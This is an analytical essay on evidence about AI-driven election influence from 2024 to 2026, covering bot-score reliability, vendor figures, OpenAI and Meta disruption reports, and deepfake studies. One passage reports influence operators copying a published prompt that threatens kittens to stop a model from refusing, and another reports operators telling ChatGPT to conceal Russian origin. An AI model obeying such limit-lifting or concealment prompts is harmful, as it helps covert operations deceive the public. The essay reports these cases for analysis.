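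Each of the four rows also applies one error rate to every conversation, but the software's actual error rate probably varies. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, ran accounts of known humans through Botometer, the tool that grew out of that research. In 2019 it wrongly flagged as bots 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of staff at the German news agency dpa. If a classifier's errors vary this much between groups of people, one narrative might score 27.6% and another 14.5% because different kinds of people were discussing them.

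Gallwitz and Kreil's more basic objection is that an analyst must choose a score above which an account counts as a bot, and the right choice depends on how common bots are, which is what the analyst wanted to find out. They repeated a study of the Twitter followers of German parties that had found 9.9% bots in 2017. Using the same tool and threshold in 2019, they got 51.8%, and the more usual threshold would have given 67%. They inspected 109 of the flagged accounts by hand, and across all the studies they checked, they examined hundreds of supposed bots without finding a single "social bot", by which they mean an automated account that poses as a person to manipulate opinion. That definition is narrow, and a vendor could fairly reply that its customers also care about cruder automation, but the objection to unchecked percentages would still hold.

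Terry and Pollick also give bot-like figures for only three of the twelve narratives, which they single out as high, and they don't say how many users each narrative involved. These figures could be high partly by chance. If each of the twelve narratives involved 100 users, and the software had a 20% chance of flagging each user, the highest figure would typically be about 26% or 27%. With thousands of users per narrative, chance would hardly matter, but readers can't judge its effect without the user counts.

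The 14–15% bot figure for the election looks unremarkable beside other estimates. The company's earlier report, *Taylor Swift and Travis Kelce Vs. The Internet*, gave almost the same figure, 14.3%, for a dataset mostly about a celebrity romance, with some political conspiracy theories. In the company's review of the year, *Deepfakes, Bots, and Manipulated Media*, bots made up over 17% of those who blamed a foreign state for mysterious drones over New Jersey. Varol and colleagues estimated that 9–15% of all active English-language Twitter accounts were bots, although this was years earlier and counted accounts instead of posts. Terry and Pollick say that election narratives scored higher than the others in the monthly data, but do not say by how much.

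The 14–15% range also doesn't single out the side that used the fake pictures. The election conversation before the endorsement included both "Swifties for Trump", which used the AI images, and "Swifties for Kamala", which Terry and Pollick call a grassroots campaign. If the range covers both, as their wording suggests, the two differed by about one percentage point at most.

### Quotes and figures in the news

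Khaled told the conference that the company's earlier Swift report had brought more invitations from newsrooms than almost anything else it had published, including its work on wars and vaccines. The press covered the company's election work much less, mainly by quoting opinions.

The most prominent example is *Taylor Swift endorsing Trump is only one election fake* (Chopra, 2024), an AFP story of 20 September that Fortune carried. It quotes Terry as saying that fakes will become "harder and harder" to identify and that older people and others unfamiliar with AI might believe them. Both remarks are sensible, but neither depends on Blackbird.AI's data, and the story contains none of the company's figures. Chopra's evidence came from other sources: the News Literacy Project, a nonprofit, had listed 70 posts with fake celebrity endorsements or snubs; AFP's own fact-checkers had examined a doctored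 picture of Lady Gaga with a Trump sign; and the co-founder of CivAI, another nonprofit, showed that X's chatbot Grok would draw a "Swifties for Trump" rally on request. *AI driving lots of fake endorsements and snubs in US election* (2024), The Standard's version of the story, has the same quotes from Terry.

The press treated Khaled's comments similarly. In Fortune's February podcast *How one company is unmasking the bad actors who use AI* (2024), the host asked how "narrative warfare" might influence the coming election. Khaled predicted that foreign actors would sow distrust in "a very automated and scalable way", and the host moved on without asking for an example. In October, S&P Global's *AI poses risks, opportunities for election, campaign security* (2024) quoted Khaled as saying that opportunists exploit any event that draws attention, including elections.

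None of these stories repeated or tested any percentage from the Swift election report. The company got publicity as an expert source without scrutiny of its measurements, but its weakest figures didn't spread through the press.

Reporters were more willing to use numbers from two rivals, Cyabra and PeakMetrics. In May 2024 Cyabra, an Israeli company that uses machine learning to find fake accounts, gave Reuters early access to a study. *Study says fake election accounts balloon on X* (Burnett and Coster, 2024) reported Cyabra's finding that 15% of X accounts that praised Trump and criticised Joe Biden were fake, compared with 7% of those that praised Biden.

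On 13 July, a gunman shot at Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania. Cyabra published its analysis the next day, and the Associated Press story *Minutes after Trump shooting, misinformation started flying. Here are the facts* (2024) reported that 45% of accounts using hashtags such as #fakeassassination and #stagedshooting were "inauthentic". The story presents this as proof that bots helped spread the false claims. It includes interviews with academics about extremism and political violence, but doesn't explain how Cyabra identified the accounts or include an outside expert's assessment of the number.

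The Cipher Brief (2024), a national security outlet, gave more detail. It reported that Cyabra had covered four platforms over ten hours, and quoted the company's vice president, Rafi Mendelsohn, as saying that fake accounts usually make up 4–6% of those in everyday conversation. If Cyabra's software flags only 4–6% of accounts on an ordinary day, its false-positive rate on such days can't be much higher than that, so routine errors couldn't produce 45%. The software might still misjudge excited people posting during breaking news. Even so, Cyabra's figure is well above its baseline, unlike Blackbird.AI's 14–15%.

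Cyabra's claims about audience were weaker. The Cipher Brief reported a "potential reach" of 595 million views for posts that called the shooting staged, partly because real influencers shared the theory. Potential reach counts people who could have seen a post, many of whom never do. But *Trump's Assassination Attempt* (2024), on Cyabra's own site, states that the false story "has been seen by hundreds of millions of accounts".

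PeakMetrics, which also sells software for tracking narratives, gave the Associated Press a simpler figure, that mentions of Trump had risen to as much as 17 times their daily average. Counting posts requires no judgement about who wrote them. PeakMetrics' *Speculation and Conspiracy Theories Surge After Assassination Attempt on Trump* also discloses its method, which was to take a random sample of 5,144 posts from X and Telegram. Expressions of sympathy and prayer were the largest group, at 17.15%, and conspiracy theories made up nearly 4% in the first hours. The sampling error on that 4% is about half a percentage point, though the company could have misclassified some posts.

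PeakMetrics lists The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, USA Today and The Telegraph among the outlets that used its work. The Journal reported that conspiracy theories made up 12% of posts in the first 17 hours. But the sample PeakMetrics describes covers only seven hours, so its published method doesn't explain the 12% figure, which was its most widely reported percentage.

Cyabra's 45% figure covers only accounts that pushed one conspiracy theory under particular hashtags, so it doesn't show that fake accounts dominated the conversation after the shooting. By PeakMetrics' count, all the conspiracy theories together were a small part of the early discussion. Kate Starbird, who studies rumours after crises at the University of Washington, told ABC News' *'One screen, two movies'* that rumouring in such conditions is "a normal thing that humans do".

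AFP also reported bot research on a specific network. Three weeks after quoting Terry, it published *'Sleeper agent' bots on X fuel US election misinformation, study says* (Chopra, 2024), which covered an analysis of nearly 1,200 accounts by the American Sunlight Project, a Washington research group. The group described the accounts as a long-standing pro-Russian network. A claim about particular accounts is easier to test than a percentage, because other researchers can examine the accounts.

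Swift was the subject of a similar story in late 2025, when the company GUDEA studied posts that portrayed her as a Nazi. BroBible's *Taylor Swift Was A Victim Of Coordinated Bot Attacks* repeated the size of the dataset, over 24,000 posts from 18,000 accounts, and stated GUDEA's conclusion as fact in its headline. The Skeptic's *Taylor Swift isn’t “MAGA-coded”, she is a lightning rod for conspiracist grievances* examined the white paper itself and found the evidence "rough".

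This kind of checking is rare partly because it is difficult. According to DisinfoWatch, when a fake video of an American congressman appeared before Taiwan's election in January 2024, AFP's fact-checkers used image and keyword searches to find the genuine interview. A reporter can't check the figure "27.6% of users" without a list of those users. Gallwitz and Kreil asked several academic teams for the lists behind their bot studies, and only one team provided the data.

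## What OpenAI, Meta and independent researchers found

Outsiders usually can't tell from a public post whether a language model wrote it. OpenAI can see what its customers ask its models to write, and Meta knows more about the accounts on its platforms than outsiders do. Academic researchers mostly work from the same public material as Blackbird.AI, though some publish enough detail for others to judge their reasoning. These sources give good evidence that people used AI to try to influence elections in 2024, some evidence of how many people the content reached, and almost none of its effect on votes.

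### How influence operations used ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) reports that the company had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since January. The total includes hackers who debugged malware with ChatGPT and spammers who sent people gambling links. Only four of the networks produced any material about elections, and only one, in Rwanda, dealt exclusively with them.

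One of the four was an Iranian operation known as STORM-2035. Its operators used ChatGPT to write articles of 700 to 900 words for five websites, some posing as progressive and others as conservative, and short comments for more than a dozen fake people on X, including supporters of both main candidates for US president. Most of the posts got few or no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone was sharing the articles on social media. OpenAI banned the accounts in August 2024, but the group came back, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) lists STORM-2035 under "recidivist" activity.

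Another network, which OpenAI called A2Z, was more like the AI-run bots that Blackbird.AI warns about. Its operators used OpenAI's models to write biographies for fake people, analyse other users' posts and draft replies in many languages. The accounts mostly praised the government of Azerbaijan, but some commented on French, German and American politics. OpenAI found around 150 of them on X and Facebook, and estimated that an operation of this size would once have needed a large team. The most popular account it found on X had 222 followers. Real people occasionally replied, sometimes to disagree. After OpenAI cut off access in June, the accounts it had identified stopped posting and stayed inactive through the elections in the EU, Britain and France. Some resumed in late August, and a few of their new posts looked AI-generated but hadn't come from OpenAI's models.

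OpenAI rates an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to whether the operation spreads beyond one platform, one community and finally social media itself. It put all four election networks in Category Two. The most widely shared deception in the report was a hoax about AI. An account on X posted a fake error message that made the account look like a Russian troll whose ChatGPT credits had run out, and posts about the message got thousands of retweets.

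Likes and shares can understate reach, however. The Rwandan network posted thousands of tweets in support of the ruling party, and none that OpenAI found got more than single-digit replies, likes or shares. But hashtags it promoted sometimes entered Rwanda's top ten trends, where people who didn't follow its accounts could see them. The party's official account, with over 300,000 followers, used one of the same hashtags, so OpenAI couldn't determine how much the network had contributed to the trends.

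OpenAI can report only on people it catches using its own models. It also has a commercial interest in finding that misuse of its products achieves little, just as Blackbird.AI has an interest in finding the opposite.

### Accounts and fact-checks at Meta

Meta reviewed the major elections of 2024, including those in all six countries that Blackbird.AI covered. Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, reported in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* (2024) that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation.

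The percentage covers only what fact-checkers rated on Meta's own platforms, and Clegg notes that several influence operations had moved much of their activity to places with fewer safeguards. Fake videos about the US election that American intelligence agencies linked to Russia, for example, appeared on X and Telegram. The percentage also excludes AI content that nobody recognised as AI, and AI content that isn't misinformation, such as an openly labelled voice clone. It is based on ratings rather than views, and Clegg doesn't give either of the two numbers used to calculate it.

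Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a flood of deepfakes on Facebook and Instagram. If fact-checkers had missed nine out of ten AI fakes and no other misinformation, AI's true share would still have been under 10%.

Meta also removed around 20 new covert influence operations in 2024. Most of the networks it has disrupted struggled to build real audiences, and AI gave their operators only "incremental" gains in productivity and output. According to Clegg, AI didn't help them escape detection either, because Meta's investigators look at how accounts behave rather than what they post. This lends some support to Blackbird.AI's general approach, which also relies on behaviour, although Blackbird.AI can't check its suspicions against internal account data as Meta can.

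There was demand for fake images. In the month before the US election, Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Vance, Harris, Biden and Harris's running mate, Tim Walz, but other companies' tools were less strict. Many of the people making these requests may have wanted a joke for their friends.

### The Clemson network

*Digital Yard Signs*, by Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, describes the best-documented network of synthetic personas in the American campaign. The network's accounts, at least 686 of them, had made over 130,000 posts by September 2024.

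Linvill and Warren could show that AI wrote the posts because parts of the software's instructions kept appearing in them. In May, one account replied to Senator Sherrod Brown by identifying itself as an AI language model trained by OpenAI. In June the operators switched to Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions, which often signed its posts or added a note on how they complied with the user's request. A few posts mentioned saving kittens. Dolphin's creator had published a prompt telling the model that a kitten would die each time it refused an order, and the operators had apparently copied it. These posts are far better evidence than a bot score because they identify the models and some of the orders.

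The accounts had conservative personas, with biographies such as "Christ is King!", and posted only replies to real users. They supported Trump, attacked four Democratic Senate candidates and praised North Carolina's voter identification law. They also backed one candidate in each of the Ohio and Arizona Republican primaries, and both lost. Many other replies were about sport, probably as camouflage.

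By mid-September the network had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one repost or like for every 23 posts. The average account had 24 followers, most of them apparently fake. But a reply appears under someone else's post, where that person's audience can see it, and a typical reply got several dozen views. If the average was similar, the network got several million views. Linvill and Warren compare the posts to yard signs that people see as they pass. They have no data on whether anyone who saw the posts voted differently.

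The network fits part of Westcott's definition of a "Thoughtnet". It had suitable personas, it gathered around posts on chosen subjects, and a single operator probably ran it. However, it wasn't embedded in a community, because it had few real followers and its accounts never answered people who replied to them. Linvill and Warren don't report real users adopting its messages as their own, the step that would make it "narrative laundering".

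None of the four election networks OpenAI counted matches this one, although its operators used OpenAI's models that spring. After they moved to Dolphin, OpenAI could no longer see their activity, so its count is a minimum. Linvill and Warren thought the network might well be a domestic campaign. In July 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a Russian bot farm of 968 X accounts, which used AI to create fictitious profiles, many of them of supposed Americans.

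### Collections of deepfakes

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they report that nobody meant to deceive in 39 of the cases. These included parodies, chatbots that gave voters wrong answers, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis who used an AI clone of his voice to speak to voters.

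For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, and it was never more than a few hundred dollars. They add that the News Literacy Project had found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI-generated ones in its collection of misinformation about the US election. They argue that AI makes false content cheaper to produce but no cheaper to distribute. Like Stockwell, they also argue that such content mostly reaches people who already agree with it.

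The cost comparison is convincing for a single picture or recording, but not for the A2Z or Clemson networks, because paying people to write 130,000 individual replies would cost much more than a few hundred dollars. A drawback of sorting by intent is that a flattering cartoon of Prabowo doesn't count as deceptive, regardless of how it affected his vote.

*Generative Propaganda* disputes the explanation. It found that influencers and political consultants tend to use AI openly, or to promote their own side, because they want to limit legal and reputational risks. If that's right, deception could become more common wherever those risks fall, even if distribution stays as hard as it is now.

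WIRED's database includes only the cases its compilers noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may have many gaps, and mention a similar list by the German Marshall Fund with 133 entries. The Eon Institute's researchers counted 44 cases in Mexico alone, so the 78 cases can't be close to a world total. The even split between deceptive and other uses could also be wrong for unrecorded cases.

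A larger collection covers only the United States. For *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) gathered 414 items from an existing deepfake database, fact-checkers and Google Alerts. They discarded those that were no longer online, fell outside May to December 2024 or didn't come from a major social network. That left 231, of which 169 were images. Trump appeared in 111 and Harris in 79.

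The team, most of whom work at Northwestern University, then compared the dates with 21 key events of the campaign. They conclude that deepfakes tended to appear three or four days before such events, and recommend extra vigilance at those times. But 149 of the 231 deepfakes appeared on six days between 14 and 20 August, and this cluster largely explains the result. The busiest day, 18 August, had 50 deepfakes and fell four days before Harris accepted the nomination. It was also three days before 21 August, which the study gives as the start of the Democratic convention, though the convention actually opened on 19 August. Based on the study's daily counts, the deepfakes of 17 to 19 August produce nearly all of the reported correlation, which is weak (0.21 at its highest).

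The cluster has other possible explanations. X gave its chatbot Grok an image generator on 13 August, and Trump posted the fake Swift endorsement on 18 August. Postiglione and colleagues caution that they found correlations, not causes, and suggest that the pattern looks opportunistic rather than coordinated. That may be true, but dates alone can't rule out coordination, just as Blackbird.AI's anomalous scores can't prove it.

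The study is more useful on reach, and shows that some AI content drew very large audiences in 2024. Deepfakes published on 21 July, the day Biden withdrew, averaged 79.9 million views. The typical deepfake surely drew far fewer, since fact-checkers and journalists tend to pick up fakes that are already popular. The study also leaves out fakes in private groups, and 45 of its 231 fakes had no engagement data because the posts had disappeared.

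AI also seems to have played little part in two of the biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, the rumour about migrants eating pets and the falsehoods about hurricane relief. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that it didn't drive either of them. Daniel Schiff, who studies political deepfakes at Purdue University, thought deepfakes had still been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility. Such hostility could matter without changing many votes, because the people who feel it most have usually chosen a side.

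### Recorded Future's case for "tangible" effects

Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, was more alarmed. Its *Targets, Objectives, and Emerging Tactics of Political Deepfakes* (2024) is based on 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. It concludes that deepfakes had "tangible impacts on election outcomes".

The dataset records what the fakes showed and what their makers seemed to want, most commonly to promote scams (26.8%). It can't show by itself that the fakes affected elections, and the argument that they did depends mainly on individual cases.

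The most dramatic case is that of Muharrem İnce, who withdrew from Turkey's presidential election in May 2023 after the release of an alleged sex tape. Even a minor candidate's withdrawal is a tangible outcome that can matter in a close race. But this case predates the dataset, and the evidence that the tape was a deepfake is İnce's own statement that it probably was. He was polling below 2%, so he may have had other reasons to withdraw.

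A fake recording of a party leader and a journalist discussing electoral fraud appeared two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023. Recorded Future notes that 13% of Slovak voters made up their minds in the last days before the 2019 European election. That figure shows that some voters decide late, but it doesn't measure how many heard the recording, believed it and changed their vote.

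The British case is the false rumour that a Reform UK candidate didn't exist. Recorded Future itself says the rumour came after the vote and was unlikely to have had a lasting influence on voters.

It also cites University of Amsterdam experiments in which people were less likely to believe deepfakes with extreme statements, but those deepfakes did more damage to the politician's standing. This is a good reason not to judge a deepfake's harm only by whether people believe it. However, participants in an experiment are all shown the deepfake, unlike voters in an election, and thinking less of a politician doesn't necessarily change how someone votes.

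Recorded Future's evidence is stronger on other kinds of harm. About 11% of its cases were pornographic deepfakes, all of women in politics. Such deepfakes can discourage women from standing for office. Recorded Future also cites one good figure on reach, that 22% of Slovaks reportedly saw a scam video of their prime minister.

Like Blackbird.AI, Recorded Future recommends its own products in the report, but the two companies disagree about language models. Recorded Future thought the models still needed considerable improvement before they could do more in influence operations than background work and "ineffective influence content at scale". That judgement fits the A2Z and Clemson networks well.

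### Developments up to late 2026

Influence operations have continued to use ChatGPT. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators generated posts for five platforms and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. Typical posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three, one step above the election networks of 2024.

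The operation put most of its effort into making the institute look respectable, and used OpenAI's models for little of that work. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the website, 34 were copied from other publications, some under the wrong author's name. Brandt, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the site listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. She judges that AI is "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" foreign information operations.

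AI personas with large followings appeared in American politics in 2026. The New York Times found at least 304 TikTok accounts featuring AI-generated Trump supporters, mostly good-looking young people who talked about Iran, abortion or the "radical left". The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, says several had more than 35,000 followers and some posts had over 500,000 views. Trump reposted content from at least one account. Based on the comments, researchers thought many viewers believed the avatars were real people, though bots may have inflated the numbers. An advertising entrepreneur estimated that each post cost $1 to $3 to make.

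Unlike the Clemson accounts, these personas attracted followers, but it isn't clear that their makers cared about the midterms. Clusters of accounts shared the same wording and pictures, but nobody has established who ran them. TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts, concluded that they belonged to spammers looking for engagement, and found no sign of a covert influence operation. An AI-generated soldier called "Jessica Foster", who posed with Trump and gained a million followers on Instagram, linked to a page selling fetish content, according to PolitiFact. Schiff, quoted in BizRepublic's *Blonde, fervent and fake* (2026), expected profit to be the main motive. A persona that exists to make money can still persuade people, but its follower count isn't evidence of a political campaign.

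Campaign advertising changed the most. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertisements in the United States, had found 33 made or enhanced with AI by May 2026. By September it had found at least 164, with just under $80 million spent on them (Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026)). The count reached 220 in October, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that total spending was more than 3,000 times that of 2024 and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

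The ratio implies that known spending in 2024 was only about $60,000, so almost any serious use of AI in 2026 would have looked like a huge increase. The totals also include ads in which AI made only some of the pictures. But the Wesleyan researchers, who find ads through news stories, AI disclaimers and their own monitoring, say they are undercounting.

The money pays for distribution, which Kapoor and Narayanan had identified as the main obstacle to AI misinformation. A campaign that buys airtime can reach an audience without a fake persona. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of the AI videos carried no disclosure. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws. Texas, for example, bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before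 an election.

Spending doesn't show how many people an ad persuaded. AI ads about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, had roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by late June, according to PolitiFact. An impression is one appearance of an ad on a screen, so the number of people who saw the ads was probably smaller. In *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, FiftyPlusOne warns campaigns of growing evidence that such ads may backfire, because Americans distrust AI. If so, some of the ads bought with the $187 million may have lost votes for their sponsors.
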